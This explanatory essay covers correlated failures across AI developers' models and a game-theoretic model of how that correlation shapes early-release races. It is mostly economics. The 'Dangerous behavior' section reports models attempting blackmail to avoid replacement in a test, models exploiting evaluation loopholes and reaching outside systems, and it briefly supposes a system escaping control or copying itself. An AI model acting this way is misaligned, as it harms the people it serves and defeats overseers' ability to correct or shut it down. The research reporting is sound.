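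Adjusting for difficulty can also remove the shared failures that the researchers wanted to measure, because the only way to tell that a question is hard for language models is that many of them get it wrong. Suppose every developer trains on the same web pages, which repeat a popular myth. All of their models then get the question about the myth wrong, so the statistical model classifies the question as hard and the adjustment removes their shared error.

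Jo and colleagues showed that this happens. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, the method detected almost no excess correlation. As they added models from other developers, correlation among the OpenAI models appeared, because questions that had seemed hard for everyone turned out to be hard mainly for that group. The same thing happened with 40 random forests, a simpler type of model, that they trained to predict people's incomes. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. A researcher therefore has to decide in advance, on grounds other than the data, which kinds of agreement to treat as ordinary.

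The two leaderboards gave different results. On Hugging Face, a richer version of the analysis separated the models into two clusters, which seemed to match who had built them rather than their accuracy or their strengths in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some real monoculture. On HELM, the models differed mainly in overall ability. This could mean that they are otherwise independent, or that they are all so similar that the data can't reveal what they share.

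### Dangerous behavior

Tests of harmful behavior are more relevant to safety than exams are. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers in invented office situations. In one of them, a model that managed a company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Models from five competing companies attempted blackmail in most runs: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in 96 percent, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

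Other models attempted blackmail much less often. In an adapted version of the situation, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did so in 12 percent of runs and OpenAI's o3 in 9 percent. The different wording makes the comparison inexact, but GPT-4.1 apparently behaved more like a competitor's model than like o3, which is also from OpenAI. The situation was also highly artificial, because Anthropic's researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement.

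High rates of misbehavior in one situation don't show how strongly the models' misbehavior correlates across situations. Two models that each misbehave in half of a large set of situations could do so in the same half or in opposite halves. Measuring the correlation requires testing the models in many different situations and recording which models misbehave in each.

Some safety tests that use many prompts find big differences between developers' models. *IndicSafe* (2026) covers ten models and 6,000 prompts in 12 South Asian languages. Alibaba's Qwen gave unsafe responses to 49.5 percent of the prompts and Mistral's model to 45.5 percent, compared with 20.7 percent for GPT-4o. Even if Qwen failed on every prompt that GPT-4o failed on, it would also fail on another 28.8 percent of the prompts, so the correlation between the two models' failures can't be higher than about 0.52. Models that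 make similar mistakes on exams can evidently still have quite different safety records, probably because their developers put different amounts of work into safety training. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) reports that five models from Anthropic, Meta and Mistral have some weaknesses in common, while other weaknesses appear in only one of the five.

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google also failed outside simulations, reaching real systems during tests. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), had already noted in February that models were exploiting loopholes in evaluations more often. Incidents involving four competing developers within a year might suggest that their models have the same dangerous tendency.

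But the incidents could have a common cause in the tests. Suppose one contractor builds test environments for two developers and mistakenly leaves both connected to the internet. Both developers' models might then reach outside systems, and the contractor's mistake would have caused both incidents. Repairing the environments would prevent both. If the models shared the same tendency, it would show up again in any environment that left outside systems within reach, whoever built it. Incidents at two developers are therefore much stronger evidence of a shared technical flaw if the developers built their test environments separately.

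A count of incidents also leaves out the models that had the same opportunity and didn't use it. To separate the two explanations, researchers could test every developer's model in the same environments, some with an opportunity and some without, and compare how often each model used it. A flaw in a shared testing service is still dangerous because it could cause several companies to overlook the same problem. In Choi and colleagues' model, however, it would be a weakness in testing rather than a correlation between technologies.

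### From error rates to ρ

The formula for ρ is closely related to the formula for error consistency. If λ is the prior risk of each technology, then

ρ = (probability that both are unsafe − λ²) / (λ(1 − λ))

For two models with the same accuracy, error consistency is exactly ρ, with wrong answers in place of unsafe technologies. But error consistency compares two models on thousands of questions, while ρ concerns only one outcome for each company. To estimate ρ the same way, researchers would need many pairs of competing technologies, including some that had turned out to be unsafe.

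Some of the figures are not on the same scale as ρ, so using them as its value would be a mistake. The 42 and 60 percent found by Kim and colleagues are rates of agreement, and two models guessing at random would still agree 12.7 and 33.3 percent of the time. Spiro's 0.77 is a correlation, but independent guesses can produce a higher one.

Two companies' technologies can differ in safety even if their models share a flaw, because a company's technology includes the systems around the model, such as monitoring and limits on what the model can access. One company might contain a flaw that causes a disaster at another. Most mistakes on exams are unrelated to safety, so two models could make many of the same mistakes without sharing the few flaws that could lead to a catastrophe.

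On the other hand, ρ could be higher than ordinary tests suggest, because catastrophes may depend on rare situations. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish errors caused by randomness in the training process from errors caused by gaps in the data. Training a second model on the same data can avoid the first kind but not the second. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples, and a certain type of case makes up one in a thousand examples overall. The chance that the dataset contains no such case is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. If it contains none, two models trained on it would both be unprepared for that type of case. With two independent datasets, the chance that both lack it is about 14 percent. Two models could have largely independent errors on common questions and still share a gap like this.

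The objection about hard questions applies differently to ρ than to homogenization. Suppose nobody knows how difficult it is to make advanced AI safe. It is equally likely to be easy, in which case each company's technology is unsafe with probability 0.1, or hard, in which case the probability is 0.5. The companies use completely different methods and succeed or fail independently in either case. The prior risk is then 0.3 and the probability that both companies' technologies are unsafe is 0.13, as in the test with easy and hard questions, so ρ is 0.19.

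A company deciding when to release has the same reason to account for this correlation as for one that comes from shared data. If its own technology turns out to be safe, the problem was probably easy, and its rival's technology is more likely to be safe too. But making the companies' methods more varied would not reduce this part of ρ. Jo and colleagues' objection therefore weakens the claim that homogenization makes models fail together, but ρ could still be well above zero for another reason.

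## How does correlation raise the incentive to deploy early?

Wherever the correlation comes from, a higher ρ means that a company with a safe system more often has to share the market with its rival. In Choi and colleagues' model, this can lead both companies to release early, because a head start is useful only against a rival that stays in the market.

### Two firms and two periods

In the first period, each firm chooses to release or test its technology without knowing the other's choice. In the second period, a firm that waited decides whether to release. By then it knows its own test result and, if its rival released early, whether the rival's technology was safe.

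One unit of payoff is the profit a firm earns in one period with a safe technology and no competitor. A firm whose technology causes a catastrophe pays a liability, L. The damage to society can exceed L, but only L affects the firm's decision. When the firms split the market equally, each earns ½ if its technology is safe and pays L/2 if it is not.

After the first period, a firm that has withdrawn a failed technology loses nothing more. A firm that deployed a safe technology early keeps the share k of the market if its rival enters late, or the whole market if the rival's technology failed. Firms weight second-period payoffs by δ, so both periods count equally when δ = 1.

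In the simplest version, testing is perfect (β = 1), so a firm that waits never releases an unsafe technology. With less accurate tests, a firm can also learn from its rival's release, which gives it a reason to let the rival go first.

### The cost and the gain

A firm that releases alone in the first period earns 1 with probability 1 − λ and pays L with probability λ. Its expected payoff for that period is

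Es = (1 − λ) − λL

Choi and colleagues assume that Es is negative, which is true when λ is greater than 1/(1 + L). Two firms that coordinated would then both wait, because releasing early would bring an expected loss in the first period and couldn't raise their combined profit in the second. With perfect testing, all the safe technologies and none of the unsafe ones are on the market in the second period, whatever the firms did in the first. If Es were positive, coordinated firms would release early too, and competition would not change the timing.

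Early release can still move customers from one firm to the other. Suppose both technologies are safe. If the rival waits, releasing early raises a firm's second-period share from ½ to k. If the rival releases early, releasing early too raises it from 1 − k to ½. The gain is k − ½ in both cases.

If either technology is unsafe, a head start does not change a firm's second-period profit. Whether it released early or waited, a firm with the only safe technology gets the whole market, and a firm with an unsafe technology sells nothing.

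The value of a head start therefore depends on how often both technologies are safe. The firm's own technology is safe with probability 1 − λ, and in that case its rival's is safe with probability 1 − λ + ρλ. The expected gain from releasing early is therefore

Ep = δ(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(k − ½)

As ρ goes from 0 to 1, the chance that a safe firm faces a safe rival rises from 1 − λ to 1, and Ep rises with it. Es stays the same because correlation doesn't change the risk of either technology on its own.

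Correlation multiplies the first-mover advantage but can't replace it. If k were ½, Ep would be zero at every value of ρ. A first-mover advantage, however, can cause early release without correlation. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper that has not been peer reviewed, models two firms whose systems steadily improve with development time. Neither system can fail outright, so there are no failures to correlate, but the firms still release sooner than a monopolist would.

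### Three possible outcomes

A firm that releases early bears the whole first-period loss if its rival waits, so its payoff changes by Es + Ep. If the rival also releases early, the firm has half the market and half the liability, so its payoff changes by ½Es + Ep. Since Es is negative, releasing early is more attractive when the rival does too. The outcome depends on how Ep compares with |Es|, the size of the loss.

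| Gain from a head start (Ep) | Best choice for each firm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| More than the loss | Release early, whatever the rival does | Race to the bottom |
| Between half the loss and the whole loss | Do the same as the rival | Two equilibria: both release early (a FOMO-driven race) or both wait |
| Less than half the loss | Wait, whatever the rival does | Both wait |

A higher ρ raises Ep and leaves the loss unchanged, so it can move the firms up this table but never down. A race to the bottom therefore occurs for a wider range of values of the other parameters. Choi and colleagues mean this when they conclude that correlation makes such a race "more likely"; they don't calculate its probability.

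Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern in their model of a common hazard, which has no correlation between technologies. When the hazard is low, unrestrained racing is an equilibrium and restraint is not. At intermediate levels both are equilibria, and at high levels only restraint is. So if companies would slow down when their rivals did, that would not show that they race because their technologies are correlated.

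### A worked example

Let the prior risk be 0.55, with L = 1, δ = 1 and k = 0.8. These are convenient numbers rather than estimates for real companies. Es is 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10, so releasing alone in the first period loses 0.10 on average.

When the risks are independent, both technologies are safe with probability 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20. Multiplying this by the first-mover advantage of 0.3 gives an Ep of 0.061, which is between half the loss and the full loss. The table shows what each firm earns over the two periods, with firm 1's payoff first.

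| ρ = 0 | Firm 2 releases early | Firm 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 releases early** | 0.299, 0.299 | 0.310, 0.288 |
| **Firm 1 waits** | 0.288, 0.310 | 0.349, 0.349 |

If firm 2 releases early, firm 1 does slightly better by releasing early too (0.299 against 0.288). If firm 2 waits, firm 1 does better by waiting (0.349 against 0.310). It is therefore an equilibrium for both firms to release early, and also for both to wait.

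At ρ = 1, the two technologies are both safe with probability 0.45 and both unsafe otherwise. If both firms wait, each has a 0.45 chance of getting half the market, which is worth 0.225. If only one firm releases early, it loses 0.10 in the first period and gains 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36 in the second, for a total of 0.26. Its rival gets 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09. If both release early, each loses 0.05 in the first period and gains 0.225 in the second.

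| ρ = 1 | Firm 2 releases early | Firm 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 releases early** | 0.175, 0.175 | 0.260, 0.090 |
| **Firm 1 waits** | 0.090, 0.260 | 0.225, 0.225 |

Each firm now does better by releasing early, whatever the other does. Both therefore release early and each earns 0.175, although each would earn 0.225 if both waited. This prisoner's dilemma begins when ρ passes about 0.53. At that point the probability that both technologies are safe is one third, so Ep reaches 0.10.

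If the first-mover advantage is smaller, with k at 0.7, waiting is dominant when ρ is below about 0.19. Above that there are two equilibria, and early release never becomes dominant because Ep is only 0.09 even at ρ = 1.

With k at 0.8, each firm's payoff in both tables is 0.05 lower if both release early than if both wait. Correlation doesn't increase this loss, but it makes the race harder to avoid. The stakes are much higher for everyone else. Perfect testing prevents every catastrophe if both firms wait, but if both release early, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 0.80 at ρ = 0 and 0.55 at ρ = 1. Higher correlation therefore makes a catastrophe less likely once both firms are racing.

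### Fear of missing out

Where there are two equilibria, suppose a firm thinks its rival will release early with probability p. Releasing early is the better choice if Ep is greater than |Es|(1 − p/2). In the example with k at 0.8, the minimum p needed to make early release the better choice falls quickly as correlation rises.

| ρ | Chance that a safe firm faces a safe rival | Ep | Release early if the rival's early release is at least this likely |
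|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 0.061 | 79% |
| 0.25 | 59% | 0.079 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.098 | 4% |
| 0.75 | 86% | 0.116 | Any probability |
| 1 | 100% | 0.135 | Any probability |

At ρ = 0, a firm releases early only if it is fairly sure that its rival will too, but at ρ = 0.5 a slight suspicion is enough. Mutual waiting is still an equilibrium, but it would be hard to maintain between companies that know little about each other's plans. Choi and colleagues don't model these beliefs. In part of their later analysis, they assume for simplicity that the firms reach whichever equilibrium is better for both.

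*Racing to Ruin* models trust directly, in a setting where a disaster would end both firms' profits. Each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational or will never stop developing. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, stopping immediately and racing until disaster are both equilibria. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

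The same paper quotes two executives who spoke at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Firms in either kind of race would be better off if both waited, so the executives' preference for a mutual pause doesn't show which kind they are in. Amodei's concern about enforcement is more informative, because a company in a FOMO-driven race would keep an agreement to wait as long as it expected its rival to, whereas if early release is the dominant strategy, each company would gain by breaking the agreement and someone would have to enforce it.

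Some experimental evidence also suggests that falling behind a rival drives people toward unsafe development. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development under three levels of maximum private risk. In Choi and colleagues' model, however, neither firm is behind when it decides, and the firm that expects to fall behind responds to lost profit rather than to the feeling of losing.

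### How much does correlation matter?

The race to the bottom occurs only within a limited range of prior risk. If the risk is low enough, firms would release early even if they coordinated. If it is high enough, both wait even when they compete. With L = 1, δ = 1 and k = 0.8, the ranges are:

| ρ | Early release is dominant | Two equilibria | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | λ from 0.500 to 0.533 | 0.533 to 0.558 | Above 0.558 |
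| 0.5 | 0.500 to 0.549 | 0.549 to 0.587 | Above 0.587 |
| 1 | 0.500 to 0.565 | 0.565 to 0.615 | Above 0.615 |

The range in which a race can happen is roughly twice as wide when risks are perfectly correlated as when they are independent. But it is still narrow, and a company is outside it if it thinks its system is probably safe and expects a catastrophe to cost it no more than one period's profit.

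A larger liability moves the range in which early release is dominant to lower risks. If a catastrophe costs nine times a period's profit, the range starts at a prior risk of 0.10. Correlation then has little effect, because a rival with such a low risk is already likely to be safe. The effect of ρ on Ep is proportional to λ(1 − λ), which is greatest when a technology is as likely to be safe as unsafe. At ρ = 0, the range runs from 0.10 to 0.123, and at ρ = 1 the upper end only rises to 0.126. Firms can still race at these risks, but mainly because of the first-mover advantage.

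### Does a firm with half the market pay half the liability?

Choi and colleagues assume that payoffs are proportional to market share, so when both firms release, a firm with an unsafe technology loses only L/2. This assumption is reasonable for harms that grow with the number of users. For example, they suggest that the model also applies to autonomous vehicles, and half as many cars would cause roughly half as many accidents. The assumption is less reasonable for a single catastrophic event, because a system that escaped its developer's control could do the same damage however many customers the developer had.

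Suppose instead that each firm with an unsafe technology bears the full L even when both are on the market. In the example with ρ = 1, two firms that release early each lose 0.10 overall. A firm that waits while its rival releases early earns 0.09, so in equilibrium one firm releases early and earns 0.26 while the other waits. Both might still release early if each expected the other to wait, but this is not an equilibrium because both expectations would be wrong.

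This is not a peculiarity of the numbers. With full liability, joining a rival that is releasing early changes a firm's payoff by

Ep + ½(1 − λ) − λL

If Es is negative, λL is greater than 1 − λ, so the last two terms add up to a loss of more than ½(1 − λ). When the second period counts no more than the first, Ep is at most ½(1 − λ), even with perfect correlation and an early firm that keeps the entire market. The gain is therefore always smaller than the loss.

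With perfect testing and δ no greater than 1, the race to the bottom happens only if liability falls with market share. Choi and colleagues include an extension in which competition reduces profits, but they keep this assumption about liability. Under full liability, correlation still encourages early release, but by one firm instead of two. In the example, both firms wait at ρ = 0, and one releases early at ρ = 1.

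### What if a catastrophe can't be undone?

The model also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe technology after one period and prevent further harm. In their analysis of a single firm, Choi and colleagues note that a firm without this option gains nothing by learning from an early release. A firm might be unable to withdraw a system if it had published the trained parameters or if the system had copied itself elsewhere.

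If the harm continued into the second period and the firm had to pay for it again, early release would be much less attractive. At ρ = 1 in the example, with liability again proportional to market share, a firm that released alone would expect to lose 0.29 instead of gaining 0.26. Two firms that released together would each expect to lose 0.10. Both firms would therefore wait. But a firm can't pay more than it owns, so if the first catastrophe bankrupted it, it would pay nothing extra for a second period of harm. It would then have the same incentive to race, even though the total damage would be greater.

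A catastrophe might also destroy the market for every firm, including one whose technology was safe. At ρ = 0, this would reduce each firm's expected payoff when both release early from 0.299 to 0.051. But the difference in payoff between releasing early and waiting would stay the same, because a firm causes a catastrophe only if its own technology is unsafe, and in that case it would have had no second-period sales to lose.

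The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model have more to protect because they already earn profits from what they have built. Correlation could weaken this restraint. Suppose a firm has an existing business that any catastrophe would destroy, and its rival has already decided to release. If the firm waits, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.55. If it also releases, the chance rises to about 0.80 when the risks are independent but stays at 0.55 when they are perfectly correlated, because the second technology fails only when the first does. A company with nearly the same technology as its rival could therefore correctly conclude that its own release adds almost no risk to its existing business.

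Similarly, in *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops while its rival continues doesn't reduce the risk of disaster, because that risk depends only on the more advanced firm's technology. When the risk is high, each firm therefore wants to stop only if the other does.

### Firms that differ

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the two firms as identical, while actual AI companies approach safety differently. A difference in risk can make early release more likely. In the example with ρ = 0, both firms have a prior risk of 0.55, and mutual waiting is an equilibrium. If one firm's risk falls to 0.45, its expected first-period payoff from releasing alone becomes positive, so it releases early whatever its rival does.

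The riskier firm then releases too, because its expected gain exceeds its first-period loss of 0.05. The chance that both technologies are safe is 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.25, and multiplying this by the first-mover advantage of 0.3 gives a gain of 0.074. The firms would have made more in total if the safer one alone had gone first. Making one firm safer has removed the equilibrium in which both wait, even though the risks are still independent.

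Firms can also differ in ability. In *International Races for Risky Technologies*, the players start with different amounts of technical knowledge, and the weaker one may catch up. In the first period of Choi and colleagues' model, both technologies are already finished, so neither firm can catch up. The model therefore applies best to companies that could release comparable systems at about the same time.

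### What determines ρ and k?

The model treats ρ and k as fixed and unrelated. Firms would prefer a low ρ if they could choose it. In the example, mutual waiting is worth 0.349 to each firm when the risks are independent and only 0.225 when they are perfectly correlated, because a safe firm with a similar rival seldom has the market to itself. Developers therefore have a reason to use different technology, which works against the practical and strategic reasons for copying each other. If they acted on it, ρ would fall and the race would weaken. Because Choi and colleagues fix ρ, they can show how correlation affects release decisions but not whether competing firms would choose so much of it.

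The first-mover advantage could also depend on how similar the technologies are, since customers may switch more readily between similar systems. If k fell from 0.8 to 0.7 as ρ rose from 0 to 1, early release would never become dominant in the example. If k fell to 0.6 instead, there would be two equilibria at ρ = 0, but waiting would be dominant at ρ = 1. Homogenization would then make a race less likely, the opposite of the model's main result.

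It is also not certain that k is above one half. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) acknowledges that there may be no first-mover advantage in AI, and cites work arguing that late movers often do better because they can learn from others. If k were below one half, Ep would be negative, and higher correlation would make waiting more attractive. k should also depend on how quickly a rival can respond. The model doesn't specify how long a period lasts, but a company whose rival can follow within a few weeks will probably gain fewer lasting customers than one with a year's lead.

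### What if waiting made the technology safer?

Choi and colleagues also acknowledge that firms in their model can't choose how much to spend on safety and that testing never leads to a repair. In practice, a company that finds a flaw will usually try to fix it, which makes waiting more valuable.

Even a small chance of repair can stop the race in the example with ρ = 1. Suppose a firm that finds a flaw in testing has a one-in-six chance of fixing it in time for the second period, while a firm that has caused a catastrophe can't return to the market. Waiting is then better whether the rival releases early or waits. If the rival releases an unsafe technology early and has to withdraw it, a firm that waited and repaired its own gets the whole market. This possibility is worth 0.55 × 1/6, or 0.092, which is more than the 0.085 advantage of releasing alongside the rival. If the rival also waits,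 the chance of a repair is worth at least 0.046, which is more than the 0.035 advantage of releasing alone.

Other models make safety depend directly on time or effort. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that longer safety research makes a system more likely to be safe, with diminishing returns, and that deploying without any safety research almost guarantees failure. In *International Races for Risky Technologies*, a player can also release a less capable version that it understands better, which is safer but less likely to win. This option could let a company keep some of its head start at lower risk.

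Competition could also reduce firms' effort on safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed, so competition makes the technology itself more dangerous. Above a certain market size, firms race even though achieving artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. This can't happen in Choi and colleagues' model when testing is perfect, because a firm can always wait and release its technology only if it is safe, which gives the firm a positive expected profit. They leave the question of how the intensity of competition would affect safety spending to future research.

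## When does correlation make firms wait instead?

Because tests can miss flaws, a firm can learn more about the safety of its own system by watching a rival's release. If the rival's system fails in public, a firm with a similar system has reason to doubt its own, even if its tests found nothing wrong. The more similar the systems are, the more a firm can learn by letting its rival go first. Correlation therefore gives firms a reason to wait as well as a reason to hurry. Which reason is stronger depends on how risky the technology is, how good the tests are and how much a head start is worth.

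### A clean test and a rival's failure

Suppose firm 1 waits and its test finds no problem, while firm 2 releases early and causes a catastrophe. Choi and colleagues calculate firm 1's remaining risk with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability after new evidence.

Firm 2's failure raises the risk. With probability ρ, a single draw determined both technologies, so firm 1's is unsafe too. Otherwise its risk is still λ. Before firm 1 takes its own test into account, its risk is therefore

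q = ρ + (1 − ρ)λ

The clean test lowers the risk again. A safe technology always passes, and an unsafe one passes with probability 1 − β, so firm 1's technology is unsafe with probability

q(1 − β) / (1 − βq)

If firm 2's technology proves safe instead, the same formula applies with λ(1 − ρ) in place of q. The table gives firm 1's risk after a clean test when the prior risk is 0.58 and the test catches three quarters of unsafe technologies.

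| ρ | Rival's technology proved safe | Rival's technology failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% |
| 0.25 | 16% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 48% |
| 0.75 | 4% | 68% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% |

Firm 2 withdraws after a catastrophe, leaving firm 1 alone in the market. Firm 1 would earn 1 if its technology were safe and lose L if not, so it releases only if its risk is below 1/(1 + L), which is 50 percent when L = 1. In this example, the clean test outweighs the rival's failure if ρ is below about 0.52. With a test that catches 90 percent of unsafe technologies, that limit rises to about 0.78.

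Below the limit, firm 1 releases after a clean test regardless of what happened to firm 2, so it gains nothing by watching firm 2. Above the limit, firm 1 doesn't release if firm 2 has failed, even after a clean test of its own, which makes waiting more valuable.

A clean test can also lower Firm 1's estimate of its risk without lowering it enough for the firm to release. The estimate ends up below its starting level if β is greater than ρ/q, which in the example means a ρ below about 0.64. If ρ is 0.6, the estimate falls from 58 to 55 percent, and Firm 1 still doesn't release.

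### Free-riding on a rival's release

The incentive to let the other firm go first is easiest to see when ρ = 1, because one firm's release then settles the question for both. The table shows what a firm earns over the two periods with k = 0.8 and L = δ = 1.

| | λ = 0.58 | λ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| Both release early | 0.130 | 0.055 |
| Only this firm releases early | 0.176 | 0.036 |
| Only its rival releases early | 0.084 | 0.074 |
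| Both wait, β = 0.75 | 0.083 | 0.047 |
| Both wait, β = 0.9 | 0.155 | 0.125 |

Test precision affects only the last two rows. If either firm releases early, both know by the end of the first period whether their technology is safe, and neither needs a test.

At a prior risk of 0.58, each firm does better by releasing early, whatever its rival does. Both releasing early is also the most profitable outcome for the pair with the weaker test, but with the better test each firm earns 0.130 when both release early and would earn 0.155 if both waited.

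With the weaker test and a prior risk of 0.63, each firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does. If the rival releases early, a firm earns 0.055 by releasing too and 0.074 by waiting. The firm that waits gets only a fifth of the market if the technology is safe, but it loses nothing if the technology is unsafe. Both firms therefore wait and earn 0.047 each, although they would earn 0.055 each if both released, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

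| | β = 0.75 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| **λ = 0.58** | Both release early, which maximizes joint profit | Both release early, but waiting would be better: a race to the bottom |
| **λ = 0.63** | Neither releases early, but releasing would be better: insufficient entry | Neither releases early, which maximizes joint profit |

The weaker test also leads exactly one firm to release early when the prior risk is between about 0.615 and 0.625. At 0.62, the firm that goes first earns 0.064 and the one that follows earns 0.076, so each would prefer the other to go first. Their joint profit is the same as if both had released early, because a second release of the same technology reveals nothing new.

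Insufficient entry is a small effect in this example. With the weaker test and k = 0.8, it occurs only for a prior risk between about 0.625 and 0.64, and it costs each firm about 0.012 at most. The range becomes much wider when being first is worth little, extending from 0.56 to 0.64 as k approaches one half. Insufficient entry can also occur when the technology is more likely to succeed than fail. If a catastrophe costs a firm nine times a period's profit, then with k = 0.8 the range runs from about 0.156 to 0.165.

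"Insufficient" here means insufficient for the firms' profits. At a prior risk of 0.63, early release causes a catastrophe with probability 0.63, compared with 0.28 if both firms wait and use the weaker test. Under Choi and colleagues' welfare formula, society is better off without early release if the damage from a catastrophe is more than about 1.04 times the benefit of a safe technology in one period. Any harm large enough to be called a catastrophe would exceed that threshold, so free-riding produces the outcome that society would choose.

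The results also depend on the assumption that a firm with half the market pays half the liability. If each firm had to pay the full liability, a firm that joined a rival's early release at a prior risk of 0.58 would lose 0.16. One firm would release and the other would wait, at both levels of test precision.

### How a better test can create a race

In the top row of the four-cell table, improving the test turns an efficient outcome into a race to the bottom, even though the firms release early in both cells and cause a catastrophe with probability 0.58. The better test only changes what would happen if both firms waited. The probability that an unsafe technology still reaches the market would then fall from 0.25 to 0.11.

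The race begins when β passes about 0.85, because the two firms would then earn more if both waited. Above about 0.94, a firm no longer gains by releasing before a rival that waits, so mutual waiting also becomes an equilibrium. Even if the test is perfect, it remains an equilibrium for both firms to release early, because a firm that expects its rival to do so earns more by releasing early too.

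In the model, a more precise test either reduces a firm's incentive to release early or leaves it unchanged. But the joint value of waiting can grow faster than each firm's own incentive to wait, because a firm that waits risks losing customers to a rival that doesn't. Testing also doesn't protect anyone if firms release before the results are in.

Choi and colleagues find that both kinds of distortion mostly occur when test precision is intermediate. When a test is poor, early release is often the best way to learn, and when it is very good, firms have less reason to pre-empt each other or to wait for a rival's results.

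### Between independence and perfect correlation

For values of ρ between 0 and 1, Choi and colleagues keep L and δ at 1 and divide the combinations of prior risk and first-mover advantage into three regimes. As the prior risk rises from one half, there are first races to the bottom, then insufficient entry, and finally no distortion, because the risk is so high that no firm would release early even if the firms coordinated. With k = 0.8, the boundaries between regimes are at prior risks of about 0.615 and 0.73. A larger first-mover advantage raises the lower boundary, to two thirds at most, but does not change the upper one.

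A prior risk belongs to a regime if that regime's distortion occurs for some combination of test precision and correlation. Many combinations within the race regime produce no race. For example, in the four-cell table, a prior risk of 0.58 belongs to the race regime, but the firms behave efficiently with the weaker test. The classification also assumes that when there are two equilibria, the firms reach the one that is better for both, which excludes FOMO-driven races.

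Within the race regime, higher correlation makes a race more likely. For example, at a prior risk of 0.58 with k = 0.8, the range of test precision that produces a race widens as correlation rises.

| ρ | Values of β at which both firms race |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.854 to 0.866 |
| 0.75 | 0.852 to 0.904 |
| 1 | 0.851 to 0.940 |

The upper limit of each range is the point where a firm no longer wants to pre-empt a rival that waits. This limit rises with ρ because, as under perfect testing, a head start becomes more valuable. The lower limit is the point where early release is no longer more profitable for the two firms together. Releasing both technologies is most useful when it can show that one is safe and the other is not. This happens less often as ρ rises, so the joint value of early release falls. In this example, the range widens almost entirely because the incentive to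 pre-empt grows. Between a ρ of 0.5 and a ρ of 1, the upper limit rises by 0.074, while the lower limit moves by only 0.003.

Fear of missing out widens the range considerably. With β at 0.9, early release by both firms is an equilibrium even when the risks are independent. If its rival releases, a firm earns 0.252 by also releasing and 0.240 by waiting. Both firms would earn 0.275 if neither released.

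Correlation has the opposite effect in the regime with insufficient entry. With a prior risk of 0.63, a β of 0.75, the same first-mover advantage and ρ = 0.8, a firm earns 0.078 by joining a rival that releases early and 0.062 by waiting. Both firms can therefore release together, which is also the more profitable outcome for the pair. When ρ passes about 0.89, waiting becomes the better response and both firms wait. A firm with nearly the same technology as its rival learns almost everything from the rival's release, and it would seldom be the only one with a safe product if it released too.

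Some firms would wait for a rival even if the two technologies had nothing in common. If a head start is worth little and the rival's technology will probably fail, a firm can wait for the rival to fail and then have the market to itself. Choi and colleagues distinguish this free-riding on the rival's exit from free-riding on its experiment. With independent risks of 0.63 and a k close to one half, it leads to insufficient entry when β is between about 0.75 and 0.78. A company that holds back while a competitor goes first is therefore not necessarily trying to learn about its own system.

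### Learning from other people's experiments

Economists studied this kind of free-riding long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Strategic Experimentation* (1999), Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris modeled several people who repeatedly choose between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one whose average payoff is unknown but the same for everyone. They all see each other's results, so each has an incentive to let others try the risky option. But each also has a reason to try it, because a good result will encourage the others to experiment and produce more information later.

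*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) simplifies the problem by assuming that the risky option either never pays anything or pays out at random times, so a single payout proves that it is good. Keller and colleagues found that free-riding makes the group experiment too little, and that the players' combined payoff is higher in equilibria where they take turns experimenting than in the one where they all behave alike. Something similar happens in the deployment model when one firm leads and the other follows.

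In both of these models, one person's success doesn't hurt the others. When companies sell to the same customers, a rival's success is encouraging evidence about the technology, but it also hurts their prospects in the market. *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Jay Pil Choi, 1991) examines this tension in a model where two firms work toward an invention without knowing how hard it is. When one completes an intermediate step, the other has fallen behind, but it has also learned that the project is more feasible than it thought, so it may have more reason to continue.

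In these models, everyone sees the results of an experiment, but in the deployment model, test results stay private. Even in the joint-profit benchmark, the firms coordinate only their timing and don't compare results. If they have the same unsafe technology and both wait, it reaches the market unless both tests catch it. With a β of 0.75, it reaches the market 44 percent of the time.

If the firms agreed in advance to share their results, an unsafe technology would reach the market only when both tests missed it, about 6 percent of the time. At a prior risk of 0.58, mutual waiting would then be worth 0.192 to each firm instead of 0.083. A firm could earn only 0.176 by pre-empting its rival, so waiting would become an equilibrium. At a prior risk of 0.63, the value of waiting would rise from 0.047 to 0.165, and the firms would no longer be entering too little, because waiting would now be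 best for the pair. In the model, a firm that finds a flaw loses nothing by warning its rival, since it won't be selling anything itself.

Sharing test results doesn't always prevent a race. At a prior risk of 0.58, a firm still does better by releasing early if it expects its rival to do so. The calculation also assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. If both firms use the same test and it misses the same flaws each time, they gain nothing by comparing results.

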